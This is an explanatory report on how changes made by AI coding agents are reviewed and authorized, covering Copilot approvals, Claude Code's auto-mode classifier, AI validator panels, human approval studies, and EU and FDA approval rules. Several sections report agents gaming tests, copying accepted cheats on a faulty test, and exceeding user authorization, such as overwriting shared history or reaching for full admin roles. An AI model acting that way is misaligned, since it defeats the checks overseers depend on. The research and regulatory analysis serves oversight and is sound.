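Every review by Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment alone does not affect the merge. If an administrator turns approvals on, GitHub counts Copilot's approval like a teammate's, and a new commit cancels it. Administrators can allow these approvals for a company, one organization or one project, and can limit them to certain files. GitHub announced the feature as a public preview, without figures on how often Copilot approves a bad change.

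Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. Neither announcement mentions an exception that would stop Copilot from approving its own agent's work. A project that turns on both features might therefore count Copilot's approval but not that of the engineer who requested the work.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. The team began with three engineers, and in five months its agents produced about 1,500 pull requests and roughly a million lines of code. The agent that writes a change reviews it, asks other agents for reviews, revises it until all of them are satisfied, and often merges it. People may review the change but don't have to.

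Lopopolo's reason is that agents produce far more than people have time to read, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output. The argument works for a product with a few hundred internal users, where another pull request can fix most faults. It doesn't cover permanent changes such as the log deletion.

The OpenAI team's speed also left it with poor code, which it spent every Friday cleaning up until it wrote its standards down as mechanical rules and had agents look for violations. Lopopolo doesn't say how many faults reached users. He says the approach depends on tools built for that one project, and that nobody knows yet how such code will hold up over several years.

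*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes stricter rules at StrongDM, a security software company, where people may not write or review code. McCarthy's team found ordinary tests too weak under these rules, because agents wrote code that passed a narrow test without doing the job, or rewrote the test. The team now writes "scenarios" that describe what users should be able to do, and often stores them outside the code that the agents edit. An AI model then estimates "satisfaction", the share of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Jira.

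McCarthy reports no defect rates either. A satisfaction score doesn't show how serious the failures are. If 98% of 1,000 runs satisfy the user, the other 20 could have misspelled a label or lost records.

People at StrongDM still define what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and what limits apply. In effect, they have given standing authorization to any software that meets those definitions. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that existing legal frameworks assume someone looked at the work, whereas nobody at StrongDM read the code, wrote the tests or built the copies of the outside services. StrongDM can name the people who wrote the definitions, and they can take responsibility for what they asked for, but they can't say they checked what they got. The copied services are a particular risk because software can pass every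 scenario and still fail for customers if, for example, the copy of Slack differs from the real one. CrowdStrike's validator had the same weakness when it compared an update with a definition that didn't match the sensor.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode reviews single commands instead of pull requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent may read files and edit those in its project folder without a check. Most other commands go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged commands. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

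The classifier has to judge both whether a command is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit a mass deletion. The classifier also checks when one agent hands work to another, because an instruction the first agent invented would look to the second agent like a user's.

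In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands and let through 17% of 52 real commands that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The sample is small, at about nine misses, but it suggests that the classifier was better at judging risk than at judging whether the user had authorized an action.

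Later results were better. Anthropic reports that in its study of 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers themselves caught 13.6%. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have done different work, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. One case inside the company resembles the access problem behind the Kiro incident. An agent asked to set up read-only access to billing tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it.

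### A panel of validators

*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, which Jun He and Deying Yu proposed in June 2026, replaces the single AI reviewer with a panel. A change goes through four steps:

1. The agent submits a structured proposal that names the target, the exact operations, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and its evidence.
2. A program scores the possible consequences and picks two, four or seven validators. They come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor, database administrator or backup reviewer.
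3. Each validator works alone, without network access, on a read-only snapshot of the system. It votes to approve or reject and signs its vote.
4. A separate gate checks the signatures, recalculates who should have been on the panel, and applies the change only if the vote passes.

The score depends on the worst aspect of a change and not on an average, so an irreversible deletion scores high even if the data is not sensitive. Missing information raises the score further. Suppose the log deletion has a base score of 0.8, the information is half complete (an uncertainty of 0.5), and the organization gives uncertainty a weight of 0.5. The final score is then:

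1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.85

For each approval, the program multiplies the validator's weight, which reflects its expertise, by its confidence. The program calculates confidence mainly from the validator's past accuracy, because a model's own statement of certainty is unreliable. The sum across approvals has to reach a threshold that rises with the consequence score. Validators in critical roles can also veto a change if their confidence is high enough.

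In the following invented example, four validators vote on the log change. Each has a weight of 1, and the threshold is 2.0.

| Validator | Vote | Confidence | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reviewer | Approve | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Operations engineer | Approve | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Database administrator | Approve | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Backup reviewer | Reject | 0.85 | 0 |

The total is 2.4, so the change passes the threshold. But if the backup reviewer holds a veto and the minimum confidence for a veto is 0.8, the gate rejects the change. If the backup reviewer's confidence had been 0.75, the veto would not have counted, and the change would have gone through and deleted the logs.

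He and Yu tested the design on 500 scenarios involving databases, access permissions and Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. They reserved 120 unsafe and 250 safe scenarios for the main comparison and ran each five times.

| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
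| A panel from one model family | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The full, mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The fall from 18.5% to 0.3% means about two unsafe approvals in 600 runs instead of about 111. However, He and Yu built all the scenarios from templates, decided which were unsafe, and used 100 of them to set the validators' weights and confidence. The test scenarios came from the same templates as those 100, whereas a company's real changes would be more varied. The 18.5% figure is also for an agent that checks its own work, so the experiment doesn't show how much a panel improves on one good outside reviewer. The panel from one model family used a small, fast model, which may explain part of its poor result.

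The vetoes and roles seem to matter. Without vetoes, the panel approved 3.7% of the unsafe changes, and with generic roles it approved 14.8%. The median check took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds and cost at most about eight cents, depending on the risk.

He and Yu counted a change as unsafe if it would break a stated condition, prevent recovery, widen access unintentionally or expose sensitive data. The log change broke no stated condition, so they would probably have counted it as safe and given full marks to a panel that approved it.

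### When reviewers miss the same changes

A second reviewer helps only with the bad changes that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes, and either of them can block a change. The share that gets past both is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here *p* is the share each reviewer misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both always miss the same changes. With independent errors, the result is 0.1² = 0.01, or 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is:

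0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%

Out of 1,000 bad changes, the first reviewer misses 100. A second reviewer whose errors are independent of the first's catches 90 of those, but one whose errors are correlated with the first's catches only 45. A weaker reviewer who makes different mistakes can therefore be a better addition. If the second reviewer independently misses 30% of bad changes, 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% get past both, compared with 5.5% for two equally good reviewers with correlated errors.

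AI reviewers may share training data, instructions and sources, all of which can make their errors more correlated. Errors in human work can be correlated too. He and Yu cite a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to do the same job could still fail together. In a simulation based on their validators' votes, He and Yu found that the mixed panel approved 0.1% of unsafe changes when errors were independent, 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, and 8.4% when errors were fully correlated.

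An organization can't easily measure this correlation, because doing so requires many changes already known to be bad. He and Yu had 30 unsafe scenarios for tuning. A validator with a 10% miss rate would miss only three of them, too few to show reliably whether another validator misses the same ones.

Giving reviewers different information is a more direct way to make their errors differ. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, an earlier design by He and Yu, combines several kinds of evaluator for this reason. A program may apply the written policy correctly but use an outdated map of the system, while a person may understand the purpose of a change but overlook a malformed field.

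### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

The formula treats each reviewer's error rate as fixed, but agents that read each other's work can also pick up each other's faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions forbade them to cheat by writing code that passed this test, and they could report the test as faulty instead.

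Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. When that record contained a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, where it was nearly always labeled "rejected". Agents can learn how to cheat from rejected work, so an organization that uses AI reviewers should consider what happens to that work and whether other agents need to see it. In one experiment, a warning from an honest agent about the faulty test cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84.

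Vaid tested agents working alone, with no example to copy. When told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out. Agents that copied an accepted cheat often cited the acceptance as their reason. They treated the result of a check as permission to do what their instructions forbade.

In networks of 256 agents, where nobody labeled any work as accepted or rejected, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Whether agents kept cheating depended heavily on their context. On a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39% cheated.

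These results are only indirect evidence about reviewers. Vaid studied agents that write code, planted the first cheat in most experiments, and ran many of them on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, the results are a good reason to start each AI review in a fresh session and to hide the other reviewers' verdicts until all of them have voted. He and Yu's panel hides verdicts this way by isolating its validators.

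### Sending serious changes to people

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, use the panel as one part of a larger system that also involves people. The system sorts changes by their consequences:

| Example | What the change needs |
|---|---|
| Restarting a replaceable program | Fixed rules |
| Adding capacity or returning to an older version | Fixed rules and the AI panel |
| Changing a firewall or exporting logs | The AI panel and signatures from human operators |
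| Deleting audit logs | Agents may never do this |

A successful request gets a signed certificate that covers one exact change and expires after a set time. If someone detects an intrusion, the organization can cancel all unused certificates of a given kind at once. Just before making the change, the executor checks that the certificate is still valid and that the system hasn't drifted too far from the state the approvers saw. If it can't get current information about cancellations, it refuses serious changes.

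He and Yu ran 500 requests through a prototype five times. The prototype needed 68.2% fewer human approvals than a system that sends every request to a person, and 0.4% of the requests it admitted were unsafe. The test ran on a single workstation with simulated targets. The reduction in approvals also depends on the mix of requests, and would be much smaller at a company whose agents mostly change firewalls.

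The sorting step is important because a person never sees a dangerous change that the program sorts too low. The program's choices matched those of three expert engineers for 96.8% of the 500 requests and differed on about 16. He and Yu recommend tuning the program to err on the side of escalation. It could still misclassify an audit log that the settings file calls "web service logs".

### How well people approve

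The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users, up from 93% in Anthropic's March 2026 figures, doesn't by itself show that they were careless. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Anthropic's study of testers is stronger evidence of carelessness, because each tester got one plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had little to lose in a test environment, so people protecting their own systems might do better.

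The same study shows how little a tired human adds to an AI check. Auto mode let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through (11.0%), and the testers had blocked only six of those. Requiring both approvals would therefore have reduced the misses to 110 (10.4%). The two sets of errors were only weakly correlated, at about 0.09, but the second check would have helped little because the testers missed almost all the dangerous commands.

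People review requests better when the requests deserve their attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Plans come up less often than requests to approve a command, and they concern something the user has an opinion on.

How a request is presented also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent later puts the raw invoice data in a file with an ordinary name and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the reviewer can recognize the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

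Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
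| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the combined effect in one place, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. Its improvement over the full log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Most of the much larger overall drop, from 55.0% to 24.2%, came from giving people more facts.

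Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. On problems that built up over several steps, the last two screens each had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. But volunteers with the plainest screen stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The tasks differed, but the contrast makes sense because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had nothing to do except review and made only 12 decisions after two for practice, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done.

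Hossain and colleagues also tested the program that traces where the data came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could block actions by itself, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A program with a reliable record seems to be a better first check than a person reading a log when data has to be traced through a dozen steps.

### Who is entitled to permit the change

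On this evidence, an AI can judge many changes at least as well as a busy person, and sometimes far better, but whether it has the authority to approve them is a separate question. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that a person's intent can come only from that person. They surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026, found that 15 asked users to approve actions as they came up, and concluded that none relied on a model alone to decide what was safe. Auto mode has since become the default on most Claude Code plans, so industry practice now supports their position less than it did.

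Their better argument is that some facts are missing from the request. A user who says "cut the storage bill" hasn't said how much risk the company will accept of lacking records in a late investigation, and a stronger model can't work that out from the words. An AI reviewer could look for evidence elsewhere. Suppose it reads every contract and past investigation and predicts that the head of security would accept 30 days of logs. The prediction may well be right, and it may rest on more reading than she would have done, but she hasn't made the decision. She might want to renegotiate a contract first, or refuse for reasons nobody has written down, and she has to answer for the missing records.

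She can, however, decide in advance to rely on the AI reviewer for certain changes. An administrator does this by letting Copilot approve pull requests for a folder. The administrator gives standing authorization for any change to those files that Copilot accepts, and Copilot only determines which changes qualify. As with any such permission, the administrator must be entitled to give it for everything in the folder.

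A class of changes is also harder to specify by an AI's judgment than by tests. A test accepts the same changes until someone edits it, but a model may not, because its provider can update it. He and Yu warn that such updates can make a validator's measured accuracy out of date. Clark and Wilson's rules require a new version of a certified program to be certified again, and the same should apply to a model that approves changes. Otherwise, someone who let Copilot approve changes to a folder in September 2026 has also accepted the judgment of whatever model GitHub uses for Copilot a year later.

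## Trading, banking and medical rules on approving changes

In some industries the law limits who may approve a change to software. EU trading firms need a designated person to authorize new trading programs, and EU banks need an approver independent of whoever requested or made the change. US medical device makers can get some future changes approved in advance. A 2019 survey of software teams found no sign that approval from outside a team reduces failures, although lawmakers expect such approvals to prevent harm.

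### A named person for trading software

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that use algorithmic trading, in which a program decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order. It is still in force. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, gives national authorities non-binding guidance on supervising firms under the regulation in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The UK kept the same rules when it left the EU.

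Article 5 makes testing and authorization separate duties. Before deploying or substantially updating a trading algorithm, a firm must set out how it develops and tests such algorithms. A person designated by senior management must then authorize the deployment or update, even if the algorithm has passed every test.

The tests must ensure, among other things, that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, follows each trading venue's rules, and keeps working in a stressed market without adding to the disorder. Article 8 also requires the firm to set limits before deployment on the price, value and number of orders, the positions the algorithm may build, and the number of instruments and venues it may trade. Knight Capital had no enforced limit of this kind on its router in 2012.

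Article 5 requires records of each material change that show what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The designated person is therefore accountable by name for the decision to let the algorithm trade, though the article doesn't list what they must consider or what happens to them if they are wrong. The firm still answers to the regulator, even for software it bought from someone else (Article 4), and keeps full responsibility for testing (Article 7).

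An AI model isn't legally a person, so it can't give this authorization, though it can run the tests and draft a recommendation. Article 5 allows the designated person to sign whatever the model recommends, and the record would look the same as if they had made their own judgment. Article 5 also doesn't require the author and the approver to be different people. Article 1 separates trading desks from risk control and compliance, but a developer with the right designation could apparently authorize their own algorithm.

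The requirement applies only to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders. A program that suggests trades for people to place by hand doesn't need the authorization. However, ESMA warns that the rules on algorithmic trading can still apply to a firm when a trader clicks on each order. An order counts as algorithmic if a program chose its price or size.

### Small updates that add up

Only a "substantial" update needs a new authorization. ESMA interprets this as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior, risk profile or compliance with the rules. It suggests that firms consider retesting after they change how the algorithm sets prices, use it in a new market, adjust an alert threshold, replace a data supplier or retrain a machine-learning component. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, calls this definition broad.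 Under it, many of the changes an agent might make to a trading strategy would need a new decision by the designated person.

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can accumulate into a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose an agent raises an algorithm's order size by 2% a week, and the firm considers each increase too small to need authorization. After a year, the orders have grown by a factor of:

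1.02⁵² = 2.80

The designated person authorized orders about a third of that size. The firm could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last authorized one instead of last week's. Any standing authorization for "small" changes has the same weakness and needs the same fixed reference point.

According to the briefing, firms must have "hard blocks", which automatically stop orders above a set price, value or volume. A trader should not be able to override one, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit. Risk management and compliance staff should take part in any change to the limit. An agent working for the trader should be at least as restricted, since otherwise the trader could get around the rule by asking the agent.

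### Independent approval in banks

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) adds detail to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets technology rules for EU banks, insurers and other financial firms. The EU's law database lists the regulation as in force. Regulation Tomorrow reports that a May 2025 correction changed only Article 22, on incident management.

Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. Firms must validate that each change meets their security requirements. They must also have "mechanisms to ensure the independence" of the functions that approve changes from those that request and implement them. According to the regulation's preamble, this independence is meant to prevent conflicts of interest and ensure that each change is evaluated objectively. It closes the gap in Clark and Wilson's basic rule, which let authors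 certify their own programs.

The log change from the first section would be harder to make at an EU bank. Article 12 requires the bank to set a retention period for its logs, based on its business and security objectives, the reason for keeping the logs and an assessment of the risks. The bank would therefore have had to write down the requirement that was missing in the example. Article 17 also requires the bank to work out how a change could affect its existing security measures. The engineer could not approve the cut herself because she requested it.

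An independent approver may still lack the authority to give up the logs. Article 17 separates the approver from the requester, but it doesn't require the approver to be responsible for whatever the change affects. Article 16 comes closer, since a bank's policy for acquiring, developing and maintaining systems must have the relevant business function and the system's owner approve the requirements. If the legal department relies on the logs, a bank could use this step to give that department a say before anyone writes a test.

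Article 17 lets a bank approve emergency changes after making them, but requires "adequate safeguards" and procedures for the later assessment and approval. This is sensible for a temporary fix that engineers can remove the next morning. For a deletion, later approval can only establish who was at fault, so a bank that lets agents handle emergencies should exclude permanent changes from this procedure.

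### Whether an agent and its operator are one function

Suppose an engineer at a bank asks an agent for a change and the agent makes it. Article 17 requires the approver to be independent of both the requester and the implementer, so the engineer cannot approve her agent's work, whether she and the agent count as one function or two.

The harder cases depend on who approves the change. Article 17 refers to "functions" rather than people or software, and its wording doesn't settle all of these cases, so the last column below is an interpretation.

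| Who approves the agent's change | Independent under Article 17? |
|---|---|
| The engineer who asked for it | No, because she requested it |
| A second agent that she controls | Probably not, because she can change its instructions |
| A colleague on her team | Unclear, because a different person may belong to the same function |
| A member of the security department | Yes, if that department didn't request or make the change |
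| An AI reviewer that the security department controls | Possibly, but Article 17 doesn't say whether software may approve |

Approval by a colleague is the most common case in practice. Under a strict reading, two engineers on one team belong to the same function, so neither can approve the other's work. "Function" could also mean the role each person has in a particular change, which would allow such approval. The regulation's preamble supports some flexibility because it calls for requirements to be proportionate to a firm's size and complexity.

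The AI reviewer's independence depends on who can influence it. If the engineer can edit its instructions or choose its model, the security department does not really control it. Otherwise, the reviewer is at least as independent of her as a colleague at the next desk. The bank would still need to name someone in the security department who is responsible for what the reviewer approves.

ESMA's guidance for trading firms supports keeping that responsibility with people inside the firm. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for following the trading rules and can't transfer this responsibility by contract. ESMA notes that the trading rules don't specifically address AI, and asks supervisors to check how firms account for AI in their yearly self-assessments. The guidance's passages on AI don't discuss agents that write or approve code, so they don't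 settle whether an agent and its operator are one function.

The banking rules on accounts also affect agents. Article 20 of the European Commission's regulation requires firms to identify each person and system that accesses their information. Article 21 requires them to limit shared accounts as far as possible and always be able to identify who performed an action. A bank whose agents approved changes through an employee's account, as Manji's did at Bashi AI, would have trouble meeting these rules. Article 21 also requires firms to avoid giving one user combinations of access rights that could get around a control. An agent's permission to both write and approve a change is an obvious example.

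### Approving a medical device's future changes

The maker of a medical device can improve its AI software by retraining it on new data, but ordinarily needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, before selling a significantly changed device. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that a maker can avoid a new application for each change by getting a predetermined change control plan authorized. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) describes the changes covered by such a plan as "pre-authorized by FDA" in the first application.

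The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that guidance isn't legally enforceable and only describes the agency's thinking. According to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact.

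Consider an invented device that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might contain the following:

- **Planned changes:** The maker may retrain the model on scans from more hospitals and newer scanners.
- **Method:** The maker tests each new version on 2,000 scans that it didn't use for training. The version must find at least 92% of strokes and wrongly flag at most 10% of healthy scans.
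- **Impact:** A worse version could miss strokes, so the maker keeps the previous version ready and watches the results after each update.

The FDA reviews this plan along with the device and authorizes both. The maker later produces three new versions.

| New version | Test result | What the maker may do |
|---|---|---|
| A, retrained on scans from 12 more hospitals | Finds 94% of strokes, wrongly flags 8% of healthy scans | Install it without a new application |
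| B, retrained on scans from a newer scanner | Finds 91% of strokes, wrongly flags 7% of healthy scans | Not install it under the plan |
| C, which also looks for brain tumors | Passes the stroke test and a new tumor test | Not install it under the plan, and ask the FDA for permission if the ordinary rules require it |

Only version A is within the planned changes and passes validation. Version B is within the planned changes but fails validation. Version C may be an excellent product, but the FDA never agreed to let this device look for tumors, and passing a test can't give the maker that permission.

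A plan like this is a standing authorization. The FDA approves a class of changes in advance, and the maker validates each change and decides whether it belongs to the class. CrowdStrike also had a standing authorization for its content updates, but CrowdStrike itself chose both the class of changes and the test. With a device plan, the FDA, an outside party responsible for patients' safety, can examine the test before anyone relies on it and reject the plan if the test is too weak.

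The maker still runs the test, and it wants the new version to pass. Automation makes this more of a problem. Suppose a version that isn't quite good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If an agent trains 20 such versions and tests each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

If the agent reuses the same scans, it can gradually fit the model to them, so a pass means even less. A plan could limit the number of attempts or require any version that passes to pass again on fresh scans. With that second test, the chance of a weak version getting through falls to about 5%. Any company that lets agents deploy whatever passes has the same problem, because an agent can try far more often than a person would.

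Medical and trading rules treat retraining differently. A device maker can get advance permission to retrain its model within a plan, while an EU trading firm's retrained algorithm may count as a substantial update that its designated person must authorize. The difference seems reasonable when the device maker can measure success on a fixed set of scans, because a trading algorithm works in a market that reacts to it, and tests on past data therefore give less assurance about its next version.

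### The evidence against outside approval

All three sets of rules take time to follow. The best-known evidence that outside approval isn't worth it comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group at Google Cloud that is unrelated to the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, also called DORA. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, the group surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or with technology teams and asked whether significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes).

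Respondents in organizations with such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the survey's group of low performers. DORA also found no evidence that a more formal process was associated with a lower failure rate, although preventing failures is the main argument for outside approval. Its data supported the hypothesis that extra approvals slow teams down, which leads them to release larger batches less often and have more failures.

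The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence than it appears. DORA sorted teams by four measures: how often they release, how long finished code takes to reach production, how quickly they recover from a failure, and what share of changes cause one. The first two measure speed. A committee that meets once a month necessarily delays releases, so it pushes a team towards the low group even if it prevents some failures.

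The result on failure rates is more relevant, but the survey could easily have missed a benefit from outside approval. Respondents chose their failure rate from six bands, and the best band ran from 0% to 15%. If outside approval had cut a company's failure rate from 12% to 2%, the company would have given the same answer before and after.

Batch size can also distort the failure rate. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of causing a failure. A team that releases 20 changes separately has a failure rate of 2%. If a second team waits for its committee and releases all 20 together, the chance that the release fails is:

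1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33, or 33%

Both teams wrote equally good code and should expect the same number of faulty changes, but the second team's releases fail far more often. Larger batches also do real harm, because engineers must search 20 changes for the cause of a failure. A company could avoid that harm by having its committee approve changes one at a time, and more quickly.

### What the survey can't show

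DORA surveyed people at a single point in time and looked for correlations, so it can't establish that outside approval caused poor performance. Some teams may have had an approval committee because they were already failing, since the report says that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Company size is another complication, because organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, which the report attributes partly to heavy processes and partly to software whose parts depend closely on each other.

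The sample wasn't random either. DORA found respondents through mailing lists, social media and its sponsors' contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges this probably limited the sample to organizations already familiar with DevOps, a set of practices that bring the writing and running of software closer together. The report's 3% margin of error would hold only for a random sample.

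The DORA survey's most important limit for authorization is that it counted a change as a failure only if it degraded the service and needed a repair. The log change would not have counted, because the service kept working after the records disappeared. A fraudulent payment program that ran perfectly would not have counted either. The survey therefore provides evidence about whether outside approvers are good at finding faults, but very little about whether they stop changes that the company should not make.

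DORA offers little later evidence on this question. Its advice page, *Streamlining change approval*, still relied on the 2019 results in June 2026. A separate survey, Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, found that change management was most effective at firms with more automation and much less manual approval. Both companies sell automation tools, and their survey has the same difficulty with cause and effect.

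### A colleague, a limit and a committee

DORA agrees that nobody should control a whole process alone, but it recommends that a colleague on the author's team review each change before it enters the main version. Automated limits can still block a change after the colleague approves it. The report's example is a check that blocks any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a set amount. The log change would pass that check because it lowers storage costs.

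This advice may conflict with the EU's banking rules. If a supervisor reads "function" strictly, a colleague on the same team isn't independent enough. A bank could satisfy both the advice and the rules by having an outside function approve classes of routine changes in advance and leaving individual reviews to colleagues. Article 17 covers "all changes" but doesn't explicitly require a separate decision for each one, so it seems to allow this. The ESMA briefing, which deals with trading, cites no supervisor's ruling on such an arrangement.

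DORA also warns against putting every change through the same process, because reviewers then have less attention for the risky ones. It would keep the change advisory board for coordination, process improvement, and business decisions that need higher-level agreement, such as how much risk to accept in order to release sooner. A board that no longer reads every code change would have time for these decisions, including whether to give up two months of security logs for a lower storage bill.

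The survey predates coding agents, and its case for peer review depends on colleagues being able to keep up with the changes. A reviewer who knows the team's code may understand an individual change better than a distant committee does, but that advantage shrinks when one engineer's agents produce 50 changes a day and the reviewer has their own agents to supervise.
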